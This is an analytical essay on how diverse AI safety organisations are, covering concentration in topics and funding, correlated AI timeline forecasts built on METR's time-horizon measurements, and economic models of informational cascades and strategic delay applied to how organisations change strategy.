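Macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-term future, has no category of its own in the lists. Its main centre was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The lists put the institute's ten people under miscellaneous technical research, so its closure in 2024 appears as a small loss from the largest category. Some related work continues elsewhere, for instance at Forethought, a research organisation with an estimated eight people. There is no comparable count from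 earlier years, so the lists don't show how much macrostrategy has shrunk overall.

### Many new organisations, fewer new topics

Twenty-four organisations were founded in 2024, the most on record for a single year. The effective number of technical organisations, calculated with the same formula used for topics, rose from about 10 in 2020 to 31 in 2025. Even allowing for groups that closed and are missing from the lists, the field has many more separate employers than it had in 2020.

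Organisations can make different mistakes even when they study the same thing. Goodfire and Transluce were both founded in 2024 and work on understanding models from the inside. Goodfire is a company with investors who expect a return, while Transluce is a nonprofit. Bad quarterly sales might push Goodfire away from a line of research that Transluce could continue, and a donor's change of mind might push Transluce away from one that Goodfire could continue.

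The new organisations work on a much narrower range of topics. The 2025 lists include 15 technical groups founded in 2024, with 83 staff in total. Six of these groups work on interpretability and employ 57 of the staff, and none works on agent foundations. The effective number of topics among the 2024 groups is 1.9, far below the figure for technical research as a whole. The median group has three people, so many could close after losing a single grant.

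### A shared reputation

Governance organisations may be alike in ways that their staff lists don't show. Leicht (2025), in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, argues that AI safety groups in policy resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else, commenting on the same broad range of issues and taking similar positions. Many also try to present neutral expert opinion, research policy, lobby politicians and speak to the public all at once. Leicht attributes these similarities to the field's few early funders and recruitment routes, and to groups copying organisations that had done well.

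The drawback, according to Leicht, is that outsiders treat the groups as a single movement and blame all of them for what one does. Some organisations took a risk on SB 1047, and most of the others also faced the backlash. Leicht compares this with the climate movement, where extreme protests do more harm to groups known mainly for caring about the climate than to groups with a clear focus of their own.

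This risk differs from a shared error because even a field with very diverse assumptions could be politically exposed. Two organisations could disagree about timelines, how dangerous AI is and what governments should do, and still lose access to the same senator because of something a third organisation did.

Leicht recommends that organisations specialise and air their real disagreements in public. One group could ally with workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, while another could advise security officials on preventing its misuse. A single organisation would struggle to do both, because officials might distrust a group that seemed hostile to technology in general. Leicht also thinks that founding a safety group close to Donald Trump's supporters in 2023 would have looked like a good bet by 2025. If Trump had lost, that group would have suffered, but other groups in a more varied movement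 might not have.

The movement may be less uniform than Leicht suggests. Safety groups already disagree about whether to work for a halt to AI development. The same list of non-technical organisations includes both GovAI and the AI Now Institute, a long-standing critic of the power of technology companies. Leicht accepts that there may be more variety than he can see, but argues that it offers little protection if policymakers cannot see it either.

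That reply also creates a problem for his remedy, because opponents who lump safety groups together when it suits them may keep doing so however much the groups differ. Leicht accepts that some attacks will be in bad faith, but thinks open disagreement would make them less convincing. He may be right, though he argues from examples and does not measure how similar the groups are. Comparing their public positions on the same bills would measure this better than counting their staff.

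Separation has drawbacks too, as MIRI's break with its researchers showed. A reader of the newsletter had welcomed the break because it would let MIRI take more political risks and let the researchers seek money from people who disliked MIRI's politics, much the same reason that Leicht later gave. Several of the researchers then applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, through a new network for agent foundations. The network received relatively little, and its members expected to keep applying for funding individually.

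## How much do organisations rely on the same evidence and forecasts?

Organisations with different topics, employers and politics can still plan around the same date for advanced AI. If that date is wrong, their other differences may not help much. Having many forecasters protects a field from such a mistake only to the extent that their errors are independent, and a standard statistical formula gives a rough estimate of that protection.

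### How many independent judgments?

Suppose that n organisations each estimate the same date and each is wrong by some number of years. The correlation between the errors of any two organisations is r. If r is 0, one organisation's error tells an observer nothing about another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The average of the n estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

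estimates with unrelated errors. This is the effective number of independent judgments. It measures something different from the effective number of strategies, which depends on what people work on.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Variance means the average squared error, assuming that organisations are as likely to guess too early as too late. If each estimate has variance v and the errors are unrelated, the average of n estimates has variance v/n. A correlation of r between organisations' errors raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because each organisation partly repeats the errors of the other n − 1. Setting this equal to v/m, the variance of the average of m estimates with unrelated errors, and solving for m gives the formula.

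With 20 organisations and r = 0.5, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Organisations | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Adding organisations barely helps because only part of each organisation's error is its own. That part tends to cancel out in the average, but the part that comes from shared evidence or assumptions remains however many organisations join. In this simple model, r is the fraction of the variance due to the shared part, and the effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/r. If each organisation typically misses by ten years, averaging 20 unrelated estimates would cut the typical miss to about 2.2 years. With r = 0.5, it would still be about 7.2 years.

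Adding one forecaster from outside the field can therefore help more than adding many similar organisations. A twenty-first organisation of the same kind would raise the effective number by less than 0.01. A forecaster who was no more accurate than the others, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise it by one, provided that people gave that forecast more than 1/21 of the total weight.

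Nobody can calculate r for forecasts of advanced AI yet, because the true dates are unknown. Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute, since they may agree because they are right. It is easier to find out where they got their views.

### Whom people followed in 2022

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, raised the worry that people in the field were treating one another's timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. One reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach a certain milestone. Most said they had heard it from smart people they trusted, and when the reader asked further, the claim led back to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His prediction came true about a year later, but these opinions together amounted to little more than one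 forecast.

In an opt-in survey, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites popular with people in AI safety, ranked the three people or groups they deferred to most on AI timelines. Compared with Epoch AI's weighting of timeline forecasts, respondents gave more weight to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and less to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety.

Following different people didn't guarantee different information. The analysts thought some forecasters had highly correlated views because they shared similar assumptions or arguments, so they also sorted the answers into clusters. They named one cluster after Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, which was therefore also a source of the field's forecasts.

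The survey is weak evidence about organisations. Anyone who saw the post could respond, and people who thought deference was a problem may have been more likely to do so. One reader suggested that the results showed whom people claimed to follow, since some might not want to admit, even anonymously, that they had no view of their own. Others may have deferred without realising it. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears a technical argument for short timelines may think they are judging the argument when they are mostly trusting the person who made it.

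### What field leaders expected in 2026

A more recent survey covers people closer to the decisions. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, answered questions about risk, timelines and priorities. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, even if no one had yet used it to do so.

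The median respondent gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. Respondents agreed much less about the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, but the middle half ran from 14 to 50 per cent.

The organisers also asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent. In a separate question about types of risk, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

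Some of these priorities varied with respondents' timelines. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. A report that shifted everyone's timelines by a few years might therefore change their priorities too.

The narrow range of dates can give a false sense of precision. The average of the 59 responses would probably be right to within about a year if the respondents' errors were unrelated, but an error they all share doesn't appear in the differences between them. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose work many people in the field read, were each far less certain in January 2026. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Superintelligence is a more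 demanding milestone than AGI, but that can hardly explain why each of their ranges covers more than a century when the middle half of the group's best guesses covers five years.

One critic said the organisers had partly created the agreement themselves. They had invited people who already shared a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central members, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in the field think. The critic guessed that this cluster represented about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

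The organisers accepted that the guest list was skewed, which they considered fair for an event about existential risk. They agreed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised the danger of people using AI to seize power. But they soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of the memos they had originally highlighted ranked below others. They thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though their data on this was incomplete.

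This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about memos, but not much of one to the complaint about invitations. Another critic listed five groups that the summit might have missed, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning, and an attendee thought that about half of them had decent representation. People who expect AGI to be far away are also less likely to go into AI safety at all, and even a balanced guest list would not have solved that problem. The memos could more easily have influenced attendees' priorities than their views on when to expect AGI, which many would have thought about for years.

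A wider group doesn't necessarily forecast better, though. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation of work ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. These dates are late partly because full automation is a higher bar than 90 per cent automation. But AI researchers have also predicted much slower progress in mathematics than has occurred.

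### One measurement behind many forecasts

Many forecasters rely on the same measure of how fast AI is improving, the *time horizon* that the evaluation group METR estimates for each leading model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

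METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

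The resulting graph has become very influential. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, took the recent trend as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, though its author expected progress to slow again.

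The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, used METR's series to estimate when AI would be able to automate coding. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher then published a simplified version of the group's model. The two models rely on much of the same evidence, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

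METR (2026) warned in January that the estimates in its time-horizon series had historically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived images poorly. A forecaster who assumes that the horizon for software applies to all office work could therefore be badly wrong.

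Human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated them as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, a pattern that might also change the doubling time.

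If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift forecast dates by only about five months. An error in the growth rate would matter more because its effect grows over time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who assumed that early growth in horizons reflected steady progress on harder tasks would all have made the same mistake.

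By 2026 METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks solve only part of this problem, because some important research work has no answer that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains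 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if progress on coding continues at the same pace, it may not show how soon AI will be able to choose good research directions.

### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year at the time, although their median dates were somewhat later. In August, Greenblatt (2025) found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jump that some people had suggested.

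At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. An AI is an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

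In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier, to medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. One reason was a new version of METR's series with a faster trend. METR (2026) had re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Some of the change in the forecasts therefore came from better measurement of existing models. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cited new models and the rapid growth of coding agents.

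By August the group was looking for alternatives to METR's time-horizon series. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the group's use of the series had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. The update added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. The group's timelines got only slightly shorter, which is some evidence that its earlier forecasts did not depend entirely on the METR series.

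Then another METR publication moved them much further. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of this arriving before 2029.

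They called METR's report the biggest single source of the change. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so much acceleration from AI by November at less than 4 per cent. Other forecasters responded within days. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report, and thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines.

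These forecasters could all read METR's report for themselves, so they were not necessarily in an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier movers regardless of their own evidence. But they could not check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR had chosen the wrong one, outside forecasters would have had little chance of noticing.

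Ignoring the report to stay independent would still have been foolish, since METR had seen evidence that outsiders had not. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended a trend in Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated. It was therefore more useful for checking METR's reasoning than for checking whether Anthropic was typical of the industry or had measured itself correctly.

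### Errors in the same direction

Past forecasts give the best evidence of whether people make the same mistakes. Over the 18 months for which Todd scored forecasts, the common error was expecting too little progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most other forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

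Forecasts for research mathematics were wrong by a wider margin. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

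Todd's explanation shows how people can make the same mistake without copying one another. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so Todd often chose a figure between the two. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, so Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours to allow for the faster recent trend, but by March thought this much too conservative. Both compromises were sensible, but they underestimated progress because the faster trend continued.

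The errors in forecasting AI capabilities were large and mostly in the same direction. But progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and Todd may have overestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by this point.

An organisation that trusted those forecasts would have risked switching too late, perhaps by staying with research that was still many years from being useful. In the example of ten organisations and one benchmark, all ten switched too early. A record of forecasts that were too slow is a reason to correct them, but if every organisation makes the correction at once, they can all overshoot.

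Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that influential forecasters have already done so. At 80 per cent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If performance on real research tasks improves as fast as on METR's software tasks, with horizons doubling about every four months, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress. But Naam argues that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, and if that continues, the delay will be longer. Five months of data from one company cannot show whether it will. An extra 20 months would change little for an organisation deciding whether to drop a ten-year research programme, but a much slower trend could change the decision. This is one reason the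 philosopher Toby Ord recommends planning for a broad range of timelines.

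## When do organisations follow each other instead of their own evidence?

An organisation's leaders can often see that another organisation has changed its strategy, but not why. New job adverts and programmes are public, while the internal forecasts and private conversations behind them usually aren't. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that seeing others' choices but not their reasons is enough to lead a whole group to the wrong choice in some cases, even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

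### Ten decisions in a row

The ten organisations in the earlier benchmark example all had the same public evidence. Suppose instead that each has a different piece of private evidence, or *signal*, about whether AI progress has sped up for good. They decide one after another whether to drop their long-term research and work on emergency policy. Switching is right if progress has sped up for good and wrong otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely at the start.

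Each organisation's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. Each organisation sees what earlier ones chose, but not their signals. If its leaders find the evidence evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

The first organisation has only its own signal, so its leaders follow it. If they switch, everyone can infer that their signal favoured switching.

The second organisation's leaders also switch if their own signal is favourable. If their signal is unfavourable, it cancels out the first organisation's signal, and they toss a coin to decide.

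Suppose the first two organisations have both switched. The third organisation's leaders know that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was, though the second organisation might have switched on a coin toss. If switching is right, the chance of two switches is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. The odds that switching is right are therefore about 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If the third organisation's own signal is unfavourable, the probability falls only to 57 per cent, so its leaders should switch whatever their own evidence shows.

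The leaders of the fourth organisation can work out that the third would have switched either way, so they learn nothing from its decision. They are in the same position as the third organisation was, and so is every organisation after them.

| Organisation | Earlier choices | Chance that switching is right, if own signal is favourable | If own signal is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 70% | 30% |
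| Second | One switch | 84% | 50% |
| Third | Two switches | 88% | 57% |
| Tenth | Nine switches | 88% | 57% |

This is an informational cascade, in which the best choice for the third and every later organisation no longer depends on its own evidence. Two refusals can start a cascade of staying put in the same way. If the first two organisations choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. This happens 21 per cent of the time, so a cascade has begun after two decisions in 79 per cent of cases and after four in about 96 per cent.

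About a quarter of these cascades are wrong. If switching is right, a pair of organisations will both switch with probability 0.595 and both refuse with probability 0.195. Any other result restarts the process. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7 per cent. An organisation that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so watching the others helps only a little.

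A vote would be wrong much less often than a cascade. If 11 organisations each voted according to their own signal, the majority would be wrong only if five or fewer signals were right, which has a probability of 7.8 per cent. The later organisations in a cascade also have their own signals, but they never reveal them, because the best choice given what their leaders know is to follow the earlier organisations.

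Better information can even make matters worse. Suppose the first organisation's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. Every later organisation should then follow the first, whatever its own signal, so the whole field relies on one signal and is wrong 29 per cent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, mentions an old remedy from the ancient Hebrew high court, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones. A field does the opposite if its best-known forecasters publish first.

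The second organisation also has reason to copy the first if collecting evidence costs any money. Its own signal could at most leave its leaders undecided about whether to follow the first organisation, so they would do just as well to copy it and save the money. A small charity faces much the same choice when deciding whether to spend two months on its own forecast.

### Why cascades break, and what published reasons change

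A cascade rests on very little evidence, however long it lasts, so one contrary report can make organisations' own evidence matter again. Suppose 100 organisations have switched, but the last 98 switches added no information to the first two. If someone then publishes a contrary report that is only as reliable as one private signal, the probability that switching is right falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If the next organisation's own signal is also unfavourable, the probability falls to 36 per cent and its leaders do not switch.

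This makes cascades different from conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent, which usually gets stronger as more people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village as a possible example. By 1947, 60 per cent of them had adopted a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one. Two years later only 3 per cent were using it, because the villagers had decided the new maize tasted worse.

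Occasional public evidence can therefore help a lot. In one of their calculations, where signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the group has an 81 per cent chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 decisions. An average of one public signal per 1,000 decisions raises this to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the public signals have independent errors, and the errors in ten reports based on METR's time-horizon series would be correlated.

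Publishing reasons is more useful than publishing only choices, because later organisations can then use evidence that didn't determine anyone's decision. Suppose the first two organisations receive favourable signals and the next eight receive unfavourable ones. If only choices are visible, and the first two organisations switch, all ten do. If every organisation publishes its signal, the first three still switch, but the third also reports that its own evidence was unfavourable. The fourth then tosses a coin, and the last six stay put.

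Partial openness doesn't always prevent wrong cascades from persisting. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that they can last forever if each organisation sees only the signal of the one immediately before it. They can also persist if asking about someone's reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying the decision becomes the better choice. A long strategy document helps only if other leaders read it and it includes the evidence against the chosen strategy.

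### Waiting for someone else to move

Real organisations can also choose when to decide. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models firms that can invest now or wait to see whether others do. Organisations that suspect AI progress has sped up face the same choice.

Suppose two organisations may each have privately noticed a sign of faster progress. Each has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a sign if progress has sped up and a 30 per cent chance if it hasn't, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. An organisation that sees no sign keeps its current strategy. Switching gains 0.4 units of impact if progress has sped up and loses 0.6 if it hasn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of faster progress is above 60 per cent. Waiting one period reduces all later gains and losses by a tenth.

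An organisation that has seen a sign of faster progress can expect to gain 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 by switching at once. But if the other organisation would switch at once on seeing a sign, waiting and following it would have a higher expected gain, about 0.13. There is a 58 per cent chance that the other has seen a sign, and its switch would raise the probability of faster progress to 84 per cent.

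But if both organisations were certain to wait, neither would learn anything by waiting. In the equilibrium, each organisation with a sign switches at once with a probability of 78 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.1, the same as switching immediately, because the loss from delay cancels the gain from watching the other organisation. If both have seen a sign and both wait, each treats the other's inaction as evidence against switching. Their estimates drop from 70 to 58 per cent, just below the level they need to switch, and neither ever does.

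In Chamley and Gale's model, when there are very many organisations, a period in which few move ends in either a surge or a collapse in switching. Adding organisations only increases the number that wait. If they are also very patient, they almost never switch by mistake, but they may fail to switch when they should. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about a field moving too late than too early.

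Organisations can also accumulate private information without changing what they do. *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) describes a market in three stages. At first, people carry on as usual and keep what they know to themselves. Then some of them learn enough to change course, which reveals their information, and everyone else reacts. A research group may similarly keep its agenda for years while its staff privately doubt that it will work. MIRI was unusual in saying publicly, as early as 2020, that its research programme had largely failed. If more groups had similar private doubts, one prominent change of strategy could prompt many of them to reveal those doubts at once.

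The rush that follows need not be a mistake. In Caplin and Leahy's model, firms receive new private information over time, and those that react late know enough to choose correctly. In Zhang's 1997 model, described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone waits until the best-informed actor moves, and then the others immediately follow. The two rushes could look the same from outside, although the first draws on many people's information and the second on a single signal.

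Decisions can end up close together without a cascade. In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, Gul and Lundholm (1995) consider people who want to make an accurate prediction but lose something by waiting. The person with the most extreme information usually predicts first, and the others learn something from how long that takes. Their predictions end up close together because everyone uses the available information well. But with more than two people, only the last two predict at nearly the same time. The model is therefore better at explaining why several forecasters settle on similar dates for advanced AI than why many organisations change strategy in the same month.

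These models imply that when AI safety organisations are waiting for a sign of faster AI progress, a period without strategy changes is hard to interpret. If ten laboratories keep their research agendas, their leaders may all believe in those agendas, or each may be waiting for another laboratory to change first.

### Do people really follow too much?

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in the laboratory. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other with one "a" and two "b". They picked an urn at random, and participants took turns to look privately at one ball, return it, and announce a guess about which urn it was. Correct guesses earned money. The ball matched the majority in the urn two thirds of the time, and participants could hear earlier guesses but not see earlier balls. Cascades formed in roughly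 seven in ten of the rounds in which they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Larger datasets suggest that people often give too little weight to others' choices. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combines 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, participants failed to do so more than half the time. They typically followed others only when the odds that their own signal was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In the 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker found that participants earned 53 per cent of what was possible in these situations, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

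Those figures exaggerated the problem. Experimenters normally told participants how accurate the signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated their accuracy from the signals that happened to come up in each experiment. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) explained in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that this can make sensible choices look like mistakes. They used the true accuracy to analyse 30,683 decisions, a set that mostly overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

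| When following others was best | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who made the best choice | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of own signal being wrong at which half went against it | 68% | 61% |

In the corrected data, participants earned 87 per cent of the possible amount when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have followed their own signal. They were still biased towards their own signal, but the bias was fairly small. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found almost no such bias.

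A group can do better when its members give a little extra weight to their own evidence. Suppose the organisations in the earlier example follow their own signal whenever the evidence is balanced, instead of tossing a coin. Two switches then mean that both organisations had favourable signals, and the chance of ending in a wrong cascade falls from 24.7 to 15.5 per cent.

Stubbornness doesn't prevent cascades, though. After two such switches, an organisation with an unfavourable signal still faces odds of 7 to 3 in favour of switching, so even leaders who require odds of 2 to 1 before going against their own evidence would follow.

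Laboratory participants also have an unusually easy task. They know that everyone has seen a separate ball and how reliable each ball is as evidence. Someone running an AI safety organisation rarely knows how good another organisation's evidence is, or whether it came from a third organisation. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *The Wisdom Of Others* that people may avoid copying because it makes them look unsure of their own judgement. But incentives can also encourage copying. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) observed substantial cascades when they rewarded participants for agreeing with others.

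### How well does AI safety fit the model?

Several features of AI safety make a textbook cascade unlikely. Organisations often publish long explanations of what they think and why. MIRI did this when it turned to policy, and included a staff member's dissent. Organisations also decide more than once. Kokotajlo and Lifland published four sets of forecasts in 2026, and each gave others a chance to notice new evidence and see how the two had responded to it. Organisations can also reverse a change of strategy, although a disbanded research team may be hard to rebuild.

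Many of the relevant choices also come in degrees. A forecaster who raises a probability from 30 to 40 per cent reveals much more about their evidence than an organisation that either switches or doesn't. But a middle option can still hide evidence. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people can choose 0, ½ or 1, the true value is 0 or 1, and their loss is the square of their error. If their signals are right 70 per cent of the time, following a signal has an expected loss of 0.3, while choosing ½ has a certain loss of 0.25. Everyone therefore chooses ½, and nobody learns anything from anyone else. Similarly, an organisation that splits its budget evenly between research and policy may be hedging sensibly, but other organisations can learn very little from the split about what its leaders have seen.

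Shared evidence is perhaps a bigger problem for the cascade explanation. A cascade does damage because organisations that copy each other don't reveal their private information, but when AI safety organisations all react to one METR report, they may have little private information to reveal.

Organisations do have some private evidence, however. An evaluator may have tested an unreleased model, a policy adviser may have heard what a minister is willing to support, and a research team usually knows how badly its own project is going. This evidence could easily stay hidden in a cascade, because organisations have good reasons not to publish it.

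Disguised deference brings AI safety closer to the model and can make the problem worse. The 2022 survey on timelines could not measure it. For example, someone can write thirty pages of arguments for a decision they made because a trusted forecaster's views had changed, and readers may then count the document as new evidence.

Suppose ten organisations have switched in a cascade, and each had a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. An observer who understands the process will put the chance that switching is right at 75 per cent. An observer who treats the ten switches as ten independent signals will put it at 99.98 per cent. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which people make this mistake repeatedly and grow more confident in the wrong answer. The cascade is then no longer fragile, because a modest contrary report looks trivial beside the apparent agreement.

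A pure cascade is a poor explanation for the growth of governance work after 2023, because the political opening was visible to everyone and MIRI also had its own reasons to give up on its research. Deference may still have made people overconfident that the opening would last, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much.

### Telling imitation from shared evidence

When everyone in a group makes the same choice, an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether the group is in a cascade or each person would have chosen the same way independently. Çelen and Kariv separated the two cases in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (2004) by measuring participants' beliefs as well as their choices. Before seeing their own signal, which could take a range of values, participants said how high it would have to be for them to choose one option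 over the other. If no possible signal would have changed someone's choice, they were in a cascade. If some signals would have changed it, they were still using their own information, even if they chose the same as everyone else.

A similar test for AI safety organisations would need a record from before they switched. Leaders could write down how likely they thought advanced AI was to arrive within three years, how likely it would seem from their own evidence alone, and what probability would make them change strategy. If their own evidence took them past that threshold before they heard about anyone else's decision, they weren't imitating. If they switched after others did, even though their own evidence pointed against switching, they were probably imitating.

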